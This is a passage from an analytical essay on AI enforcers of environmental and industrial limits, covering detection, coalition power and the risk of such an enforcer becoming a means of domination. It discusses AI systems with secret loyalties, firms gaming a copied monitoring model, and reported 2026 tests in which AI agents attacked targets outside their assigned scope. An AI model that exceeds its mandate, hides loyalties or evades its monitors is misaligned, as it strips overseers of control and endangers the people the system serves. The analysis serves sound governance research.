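Detecting a violation can take much less ability than designing the plant that causes it. Heat, mass and the composition of the air are hard to hide, so an enforcer could find a plant by measuring temperature, even if it understood none of the plant's machinery.

Rapid industrial growth is visible in a different way, because it changes what an economy makes. Machinery accounts for 1.1 per cent of output in today's US economy, but 17.1 per cent in the fastest-growing version of Binder's model. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. A region whose output shifts this way is probably building factories to build more factories, and its smelters, power stations and building sites would be visible from space.

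The enforcer could also control a few supplies that every automated factory needs, most obviously computer chips. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that production of advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. Another reader noted that simpler chips would be much easier to make in large numbers.

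A tax on chips and robots would probably slow the factories' growth but not stop it. In Binder's tables, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. He calls such an effect insignificant, which seems too dismissive, since seven extra months could give a court time to rule. To stop the growth, the enforcer would have to cut off the chips completely before the firms stockpiled them or built their own chip plants.

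Governments can also restrict the supply of AI models themselves. According to Binder, the US government temporarily controlled exports of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Such a restriction works while the model runs on computers its developer controls, but not against a firm that already has a copy.

### Where the enforcer must know more

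Instruments that measure known hazards don't help with one that nobody has recognised yet. If the enforcer waits until fish die, it can identify the poison with fairly ordinary chemistry. But if a substance persists or an organism reproduces, the enforcer has to predict the harm beforehand. Predicting harm can take more ability than inventing the product, because the firm that invented it only had to make something that worked, while the enforcer has to consider everything it might do in rivers, soil and human bodies.

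Tests on living things also take time that faster computers can't remove. If a compound's safety test takes two years and the firm may sell the compound in the meantime, production that doubles every four months will grow 64-fold before the result arrives. A better AI system might predict the result from the compound's structure, but somebody still has to check such predictions in animals or cells, and more computing power won't speed up a cancer that takes ten years to appear.

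The number of new products would also grow. If firms introduced 1,000 new substances in one year and the number doubled annually, they would introduce 32,000 five years later. The enforcer's laboratories would have to grow just as fast. A director with enough power over the firms could instead make new products wait for the laboratories. It would then need less knowledge, but the firms would lose sales.

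The enforcer also needs more ability if factories are concealed, particularly if small machines work as well as their supporters hope. A factory a fifth of the normal size in every dimension has 1/125 of the mass. If it runs five times as fast, it handles about 1/25 of the material, and presumably gives off a similar fraction of the heat. Such a factory would be harder to find and quicker to copy. Satellites could still detect the combined heat of many thousands of them, but perhaps only after their number had doubled several more times.

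An enforcer that watches physical limits could therefore manage with much weaker AI than the firms have, as long as it gets good measurements. An enforcer that has to approve new organisms and chemicals would need AI that is not much weaker than the firms', and if its AI falls behind, the safest response is to approve fewer of them.

### Are the major powers strong enough?

Shulman argued in 2021 that governments could restrain dangerous companies because their leaders want to survive and because the governments' economies are so large. He put the US economy at more than 20 trillion dollars a year, the United States with its NATO allies and Japan at more than 40 trillion, and China at more than 14 trillion. He noted that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. He argued that these powers could sacrifice a lot for safety and still stay ahead of everyone else.

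He put the world economy at more than 130 trillion dollars, which would make these powers' share only about 42 per cent. But that total seems to be adjusted for differences in local prices, while his figures for the countries are not. At market exchange rates, the world economy was then about 85 trillion dollars, so their share was closer to two-thirds.

The proportions have changed little. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the United States at about 25 per cent of world output, or over 50 per cent with its allies. China accounts for about a sixth.

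Output in dollars is only a rough guide to physical power, because it includes services such as haircuts and legal advice. China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing, far more than its share of total output. A coalition that included China would have an overwhelming industrial lead over any country outside it, but a Western coalition that had to restrain China would lack such a lead and would also face China's nuclear weapons.

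Shulman added that his argument could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the major powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before those powers could block them. Another participant in the discussion suspected that aligned AI systems would need a significant head start on all unaligned ones.

A small country that matched the major powers in AI would not immediately have their factories. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article on a model of competition between AI powers, makes a similar point about DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built strong AI cheaply. Better efficiency can close a gap in AI ability, but not a gap in infrastructure.

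A country with 1 per cent of the world's industry would have to double its industry 6.6 times to match what the rest of the world has now. At one doubling a year, the major powers would have more than six years to respond, and longer if they grew too. Weapons are a more serious exception, because a laboratory could release an engineered disease without a large economy behind it.

The major powers could also lose their lead by starting late. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Waiting two years to see whether automated factories are safe would therefore give that advantage to a rival that did not wait, though a coalition that began ten times as large would still be ahead.

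*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how such leads develop between two competing economies. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some early leads faded as the follower copied and invested, while others grew until the follower could no longer compete. Intervening while the gap was small worked much better than intervening later. The model leaves out misaligned AI, and Sytsma presents the results as patterns rather than forecasts. The results suggest that an enforcer would find it harder to restrain a country with loose rules each year that country pulled ahead.

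Copying could weaken a coalition's lead even if nobody attacked it. Forethought expects American AI companies to sell their services to factories abroad, where most of the world's workers and machines are. In its example, American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, which are then in Germany. Preventing this would take a large government effort, because companies would lose sales.

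A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and leaks happen at an ordinary human pace, so they could not keep up with a country progressing 100 times faster than normal. That seems right for stolen documents but less convincing for robots a customer has bought, because the customer's own AI could take them apart and study them at machine speed.

### Does keeping the limits mean falling behind?

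A coalition that spends money on clean water and enforcement has less to invest, so a careless rival may outgrow it. Christiano illustrates how quickly this could happen with an investor who saves 95 per cent of income when the average is 99.

If growth is proportional to saving, and average wealth has grown by a factor of G, this investor's share of the world economy has changed by a factor of

G^(95/99 − 1)

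When G is 10,000, this comes to 0.69, so the investor's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold but their share has fallen by 31 per cent. They would lose half of their share, as Christiano estimated, if they saved only about 91.5 per cent.

An enforcer that cost 4 per cent of output would therefore weaken the coalition sooner if the economy doubled faster. The coalition would lose nearly a third of its share while the economy grew 10,000-fold. That growth would take more than 250 years if the economy doubled every 20 years, and about 13 years if it doubled every year. Christiano also pointed out that ordinary taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

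Critch accepted that supporting people takes few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years of the race, when groups that care only about power might build up many advantages, each too small to alarm a regulator.

Small advantages in growth accumulate slowly. A rival that saves 99 per cent rather than 95 needs about 25 doublings of the economy to double its lead. Energy could provide a much larger advantage. In Binder's model, an economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year if it burns fossil fuels, 0.50 if it relies on nuclear power, and 0.45 if it uses solar panels with batteries.

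The table shows how long a coalition would stay ahead of a rival if it started ten times as large. Each duration is the natural logarithm of 10 divided by the difference between the two growth rates.

| What the coalition does | Coalition's growth rate | Rival's growth rate | Years until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% while the rival saves 99% | 0.758 | 0.79 | 72 |
| Uses nuclear power while the rival burns cheap fossil fuels | 0.50 | 0.79 | 8 |
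| Uses solar power while the rival burns cheap fossil fuels | 0.45 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Uses nuclear power after the rival's oil and gas costs have risen fivefold | 0.50 | 0.58 | 29 |
| Stops growing because it has reached a limit | 0 | 0.79 | 3 |

Fossil fuels might not give the rival such an advantage for long. Binder estimates that building an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil, and at a growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy would reach that size in less than two years. Coal would last much longer, so a rival that didn't care about the climate could keep some of its advantage.

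The last row matters most for habitability. A coalition that has reached its limit on heat or land has to stop expanding, so it can't keep up with a rival that ignores the limit, however much it saves. It would have about three years to make the rival stop before it had to abandon the limit itself. Many international negotiations take longer than that, so the agreement and the means of enforcing it would have to exist before the coalition reached the limit.

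If the enforcer works, though, the rival has to use clean energy and stop at the limit too. The competitive disadvantage lasts only while the coalition obeys rules it cannot impose on others. A coalition therefore has less reason to fear falling behind if it enforces a rule on others early. If it starts with strict rules at home and leaves foreign violators for later, it steadily weakens relative to them.

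Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could in principle stop competition from pushing the world into a future almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. A defensive advantage would help careful countries survive without growing as fast as their rivals. But it would not help an enforcer shut down a foreign factory, because the violator could use the same defences to keep the enforcer out.

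### When the enforcer and the firms use the same AI

Few companies can train the most capable AI systems, so an enforcer may well use the same underlying model as the firms it watches. It could then be faster than every firm and have much more computing power, yet still overlook the same dangers they do.

Suppose the AI system that designs a firm's chemicals fails to recognise one dangerous compound in ten. If the enforcer checks the firm's compounds with an unrelated system that also misses one in ten, about one dangerous compound in 100 gets past both. If the enforcer instead uses an exact copy of the firm's system and gives it the same evidence, one in ten still gets through, and running 1,000 copies doesn't help. An unrelated system that missed half of all dangerous compounds would be a better choice than the copies, because only about one in 20 would get past both it and the firm's system.

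In practice the enforcer's copy would have different evidence, such as satellite images and readings from its own meters. That would help it catch a firm that hid a chemical leak. It would help much less if both systems shared a mistaken belief about chemistry, since both could wrongly conclude that the same molecule was harmless.

A dishonest firm could also practice on its own copy of the enforcer's system. Suppose the system wrongly approves one dangerous design in 10,000. A firm that tried a million dangerous designs would find about 100 that passed, and it would need to submit only one. The enforcer could limit how many designs a firm submits, but not how many it tries on its own computers.

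An enforcer that uses the same model as the firms can predict how a firm's AI will react to a new rule by testing the rule on its own copy, and it doesn't fall behind when the firms upgrade. The director could keep these benefits by using the shared model alongside a system from a different developer, trained on different data. The director could also forbid the firms to buy the second system, so that they couldn't practise on it. But then fewer users would find its faults, and the director would have to pay for most of its development.

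Two developers may still train their systems on much the same scientific papers and pass on the same errors. Physical tests provide a more independent check because living cells' reactions to a compound don't depend on what has been published about it. Suppose both systems have approved 10,000 compounds, including 100 dangerous ones. If a laboratory tests 300 at random, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dangerous compound. The director would still not know which others were dangerous, but it would know that both systems had missed something, and it could suspend approval of similar compounds until researchers found out why.

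## How an enforcer could become a means of domination

An enforcer that can find and close any factory that threatens habitability can also use the same sensors, power switches and officers to close a factory whose owner supports the opposition. A president who directed it could disable a rival's industry, spare an ally's, and make it very hard for anyone else to win the next election.

A director could do this using only real violations. If ten firms finance an opposition party and violations are as common among them as among America's large hazardous-waste producers, the director could find lawful grounds to act against eight or nine. Even a short freeze on expansion could ruin a firm whose lenders were deciding whether to renew a loan. Other owners would notice and be more careful about which party they supported, so the director might need to close very few plants.

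An enforcer could come to dominate people in three ways. The director may abuse it, as in that example. A faction, such as a group of officials or the company that built the AI, may take control of it for its own benefit. Or the AI may exceed its mandate without being told to. Protecting against one of these can make another more likely. For example, an AI that refuses bad orders is some defence against an abusive president, but it may misjudge which orders are bad.

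### Green Leviathan

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh begins *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) with a story about how environmental protection could end in domination. An eco-terrorist leaves prison after 20 years and is delighted to find that people and nature have survived. But the authorities prevented a climate catastrophe by using smart technology to control and manipulate everyone's behaviour, which has turned the whole green world into a prison.

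The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the 17th century that people need an all-powerful ruler, the Leviathan, because life without one would be brutal. Coeckelbergh rejects a green version of this ruler but doesn't dismiss the argument for it. If warming became so bad that everyone fought over what was left, people might feel they had no choice but to accept such a ruler.

Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, describes a scenario in which AI rules the Earth because people can't be trusted with their freedom. He compares it to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks free will is a burden that the Church should relieve people of. Coeckelbergh calls the scenario science fiction and uses it to illustrate a dilemma.

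The dilemma involves two kinds of freedom distinguished by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative freedom is the absence of interference, so a ban on petrol cars reduces it. Positive freedom is mastery over oneself. A government could avoid bans by nudging people, for example by making the meatless meal the easiest one to choose, but nudging bypasses their judgement and so reduces their positive freedom. Leaving people alone does little about climate change, while a green dictatorship might solve the problem but take away both freedoms.

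Coeckelbergh answers partly with a compromise of the kind that European countries attempt, and partly with a different idea of freedom, taken from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. They judge freedom by what people are actually able to do, such as live a long life, live with others and take part in politics. By this standard, a ban on draining an aquifer can make a town freer even though it restricts the company that owns the pumps. Coeckelbergh would also use AI to show who does the damage and who suffers from it, so that humanity in general isn't blamed.

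This account suits habitability limits fairly well. By this account, an enforcer that keeps the water clean but ends elections would also be wrong, because taking part in politics is one of the abilities that count. The account is less useful against a director who lies about the purpose of an order. Berlin warned that rulers could justify coercion by claiming to know what people would want if they understood their own interests, and a director could make the same claim about people's abilities.

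Ritter (2022), in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, admires the book but notes that it gives no specific instructions. He asks whether strong, democratic global institutions are politically possible. Without them, the enforcer would have to take orders from a leading state, a coalition or some other body that does not answer to most of the people whose factories the enforcer could close.

### Bostrom on surveillance and world government

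Bostrom acknowledges that stronger surveillance and global governance could have serious downsides. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let a majority impose its views on people now protected by anonymity. People who know that everything they say is recorded may also become more guarded and conventional.

A world government would be a single point of failure. Today, people under a bad government can look abroad and see that another policy works better. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, that government might never allow anyone to try the alternatives that would show its policies were wrong.

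Bostrom's most extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that at 140 dollars per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The scheme is meant for a world where almost anyone could destroy a city, not for slow environmental harm.

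An enforcer of industrial limits could monitor pipes and fences without monitoring people, at least while factories are large. If harmful factories became small enough to fit in a garage, an enforcer that had to find every one would need to see inside people's garages.

Bostrom argues for building such systems early because governments might need decades to negotiate an agreement and many years to build a reliable surveillance system, but might have only days to respond to a new danger. They could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He calls the risk of doing this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch the system on.

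He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by replacing a cruder one that governments would otherwise rush to build in a crisis. Governments do act hastily in emergencies, so this is plausible if a crisis is coming. But if a production web never develops, the world will have run the risk of tyranny for nothing.

The powers he has in mind are also fairly narrow. He wants governments to be able to stop activities that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. Draining a city's drinking water would probably qualify, but adding a tenth of a watt of waste heat per square metre might not. He is less demanding at the global level. He says that one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else would, in theory, be enough to prevent devastation. Everyone else would then have no protection from that superpower.

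### Hanson's objections and the liberal replies

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (November 2018) that Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government but not unfamiliar dangers. Hanson also said he had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He worried that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say it leads to bad law.

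The point about data is a good argument against universal surveillance of individuals, but a weaker one against limits on industry. For example, scientists have decades of measurements showing that carbon dioxide is rising. No such data exist for a production web, so the warning about extreme cases still applies to an enforcer that governments would build mainly to stop one.

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson describes the unfamiliar danger that a world government could destroy itself by falling just once into a self-destructive mood or some other kind of broken thinking. He compares this to a person whose mood changes every month and for whom one suicidal month would be fatal. That person would need about a thousand safe months in a row to live to 83. When there are many powers, one that destroys itself leaves its land and resources to others that have not.

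One reader replied that well-designed governments don't swing at random from month to month, because a shift in public opinion has to last through several elections before it controls a legislature. That stability makes a large difference over long periods. A government with a one in 1,000 chance of ruin each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If careful design cuts the yearly risk to one in 10,000, its chance of lasting that long rises to 90 per cent.

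Hanson's argument also assumes that a power can ruin itself without ruining the others. When a country poisons its own river, its neighbours survive and learn from the mistake, but the assumption fails when a country releases a persistent chemical or an organism that spreads around the world. His argument is therefore a good reason to leave rivers and farmland to separate local enforcers, and to give a global enforcer only the few limits that are global.

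Hanson had taken some comfort in thinking that present forms of government would manage the whole world badly and probably wouldn't last. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries that this could change under futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets select the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might block every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. An AI that did the work of a world government well would remove the same comfort.

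According to a post on Econlib (2005), a totalitarian regime's survival depends on finding successors who still believe in it. The regime could shield future leaders from outside influences, but then it would fall behind freer countries. On this view, the great dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government.

An AI enforcer with worldwide reach could provide both. It wouldn't grow old or lose its convictions, and it could close the factories that would let a freer country pull ahead. Every past tyranny may have eventually ended or changed, but this is weak evidence about a tyranny with such an enforcer.

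Liberal critics of Bostrom add that governments often fail to solve environmental problems even when they have the power to. Many subsidise farming that drains aquifers, because farmers are better organised than the people it harms. A world authority that faced the same pressures would presumably make the same mistakes on a larger scale. It would also have to stay in power to do its job, so it might come to see any dissent, or any new industry that could finance its opponents, as a threat to the planet.

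These critics would rather rely on defensive technology, such as vaccines and better masks to protect against engineered diseases. Bostrom's defenders answer that he analyses surveillance without recommending it overall, and that an authority with strong powers over one subject is not a world government.

The faith in protective technology is less convincing for an enforcer of habitability limits, because masks and similar equipment can't protect people from the loss of farmland. The argument about incentives is much more worrying, because a director under pressure from industry could exempt friendly companies and close their competitors. The pollution would then continue under a tyrannical enforcer.

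### Seizing power with few people

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over the country. Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three of its nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

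Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this protection, because a small group could use AI systems to do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal would once have stopped it. They describe three main dangers: AI systems that are loyal only to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

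An enforcer could combine these dangers. Its AI would take orders from the director, and it might well be the most capable system in the country, because it would have to understand what firms are doing. A secret loyalty would be particularly hard to notice. The AI could treat a million factories fairly and ignore violations only at the dozen owned by the person who had tampered with it. Auditors who tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen factories would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of the dozen.

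A larger staff can also make it more likely that someone will publicly refuse an order. Suppose an order to close the opposition's factories needs 500 inspectors, engineers and officers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing publicly. If they decide independently, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one refuses. With a staff of five, the chance is 5 per cent. Real employees influence one another, so fear may keep all 500 quiet, or one refusal may encourage many more.

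Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to powerful AI. An enforcer could also rely on people to carry out its orders. For example, an engineer at the electricity company might have to read the order and operate the switch by hand. This would add hours to the response, which is acceptable unless the activity doubles within days. The violator could try to bribe the engineer, so the director would need a second engineer who could act if the first refused without giving a reason.

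Plotters who replace the enforcer's staff with AI also put themselves at risk. Once the people who could have stopped the enforcer are gone, the plotters have to trust the AI to keep obeying them. If it doesn't, a coup by a few people could leave the AI in charge.

### An AI that exceeds its mandate

An enforcer's AI could overstep its authority without wanting power for its own sake. Suppose the director tells it to keep waste heat below a limit. That task becomes harder if parliament plans to cut the enforcer's budget or a judge orders the enforcer to reopen a plant. An AI that pursued the limit too single-mindedly might treat both the parliament and the judge as obstacles.

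Events in 2026 made this much less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly.

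In September, The Next Web reported on simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards turned off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

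None of these systems was an enforcer, and most of the incidents happened in hacking tests, where developers had asked the AI to attack something. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol covers only two models. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a more capable AI will be better at staying within its instructions.

Even a very low rate of overstepping would matter in an enforcer. If it made one decision about each of a million facilities every month, and exceeded its authority in one decision out of a million, it would overstep about once a month. Each case could involve a power station or a waterworks.

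OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because no city depended on it. A director whose AI enforcer supervised every chemical works would find it harder to switch off, since violators could take advantage while it was off. The director would need a simpler fallback, such as human inspectors and fixed alarms, and would have to practise using it while the AI was still working well.

### Testing the safeguards

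The table compares six safeguards against the three routes. None works well against all of them.

| Safeguard | The director abuses the enforcer | A faction captures it | The AI exceeds its mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Makes abuse easier to prove | Limits what the faction can claim to do lawfully | Gives testers a clear line to check |
| Separate bodies for detection and force | Weak if the director appoints the heads of both | The faction has to capture both | Helps if the bodies use different AI |
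| Consent of several parties | Strong unless they conspire | Strong against a small faction | Works only if the AI physically cannot act alone |
| Public evidence | Can reveal unfair choices of target | The same, while the faction lets people publish | Reveals mistakes after they happen |
| Courts | Strong while the director obeys them | Weak if the faction appoints the judges | Too slow to stop a fast action |
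| Expiry date | Strong if somebody else decides on renewal | The faction may control the renewal | Works only if the system stops when its authority does |

An enforcer with a narrow mandate can still be dangerous if its equipment lets it do more than the mandate allows. A law that mentions only waste heat gives little protection if the enforcer can switch off the whole electricity grid. It is safer to limit the equipment as well, for example with a switch that prevents new machines from starting but can't cut off a hospital. A general duty not to endanger habitability would undo much of this protection.

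Brazil already separates detection from enforcement. Its space research institute monitors deforestation, and its environmental police act against it. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro disputed the institute's figures, and its director lost his job. The figures stayed public and the satellites kept working, so the separation had some value. But one president had authority over both bodies, and scientists may hesitate to publish figures the president dislikes if they fear losing their jobs. An international fund could employ them instead.

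Public evidence can show that a director is choosing targets unfairly. Suppose 1,000 factories have equally serious violations, and half of them belong to supporters of the opposition. If the director closes 40 factories, including 30 that belong to opposition supporters, fair selection would pick that many or more of theirs only about one time in 900. Outsiders can calculate this only if the director also publishes the cases it decided not to pursue. Violators could use the same records to learn what the sensors miss, so the director might delay publication by a few months, which could hide abuse until after an election.

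A court can stop a president who accepts its authority, but a foreign factory owner may have no right to appear before it. An owner who does have that right may go bankrupt before winning. Judges could hear challenges to temporary freezes before other cases and limit how often the director may renew a freeze. Otherwise the director could keep a rival's plant closed for a year with a series of three-day freezes, each too short for a hearing.

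Expiry dates are often weaker than they look. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two until 2020. An enforcer that had prevented disasters would be even easier to renew. The founders could require a larger majority for each renewal, though this would also make it easier for polluters to end an honest enforcer.

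### What each veto costs

Requiring several parties to agree is probably the best protection against an abusive director. Bostrom suggests something similar for surveillance, with a system that can't operate unless several independent parties permit it. But any one of the parties could also veto a justified order.

Suppose each party approves 95 per cent of justified orders, but also 30 per cent of abusive ones because it is careless or has something to gain. The table shows the results if the parties decide independently.

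| Consent needed from | Abusive orders that pass | Justified orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 30% | 95% |
| Both of two | 9% | 90% |
| All of three | 3% | 86% |
| All of five | 0.2% | 77% |
| Any four of five | 3% | 98% |

Requiring four of five parties to approve an order stops abuse about as well as requiring three of three, and it lets through many more justified orders. The advantage disappears if the parties aren't independent, which may be the case when five ministers all read a summary by the same AI.

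Review by several parties also delays the response. If five parties each take a month to review the file in turn, the response lag grows by five months. In that time, an activity that doubles every year grows by a third, which a director could usually tolerate, but one that doubles every month grows 32-fold. If the parties review the file at the same time, the delay is one month and the faster-growing activity only doubles. An appeal that takes a further year would let that activity grow another 4,096-fold.

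The director can avoid part of this trade-off by making firms wait for permission before they start, so that a slow decision delays a possible danger instead of giving it time to grow. But this creates a less visible way to abuse the system. A licensing office can ruin a rival by never answering, which leaves the rival without a decision to challenge, as it would have with a closure order. The office would have to publish how long each applicant waits, and a court would have to be able to set it a deadline.

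If an activity could double every few days, even a month's delay is too long, so the enforcer would have to act first and ask for consent afterwards. The founders could restrict this power to a short list of hazards, such as self-spreading organisms, and to steps that officials can reverse.

### The risk of having no enforcer

Supporters of an enforcer can argue that extinction is permanent, while people under a tyranny may one day overthrow it. A world without an enforcer might not be free either. In Critch's stories, people lose their land and water to companies that they can't vote out, sue or switch off. Accepting an authority over a few physical quantities, with several parties sharing control of it, could be a small sacrifice to prevent that.

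Opponents can point out that there have been many tyrannies, while the production web is still hypothetical. An AI enforcer might also remove the weaknesses that brought earlier tyrannies down, so people might be unable to overthrow a new one. And it might not protect the environment, because a director with no rivals would have little reason to obey its own limits.

A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Building the enforcer makes sense if

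a × r > b × w

where a is the chance of an environmental catastrophe without the enforcer, r is the share of that risk it removes, b is the chance of lasting tyranny that it adds, and w is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. The table assumes that the enforcer removes half the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe without an enforcer | Tolerable added chance of tyranny if it is half as bad | If it is equally bad |
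|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The middle row uses the lowest chance that Critch gave in 2021 for people dying out after gradually giving up control, and the last row uses his 2024 estimate for industrial dehumanization. A sceptic might think even the figure in the first row is too high. Nobody can measure these quantities, and people who accept Critch's later figure will tolerate an enforcer that the sceptic would find unacceptable.

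The choice is easier when each part of the enforcer is considered separately. Public measurements of air, water and heat would protect people at little risk, since they give a tyrant hardly any power to stop anything. Trade restrictions are more dangerous, but a coalition needs many customs officers and companies to apply them. A remote switch in every factory would be by far the most useful part to a tyrant, so a cautious director would leave it until last.

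Waiting is also dangerous, because the switches may be impossible to install once firms can resist. If a harmful activity starts at a hundredth of the dangerous level and doubles every month, the director has less than seven months to agree on the rules, install the switches and use them. The director would have to install them before anyone could show that they were necessary.
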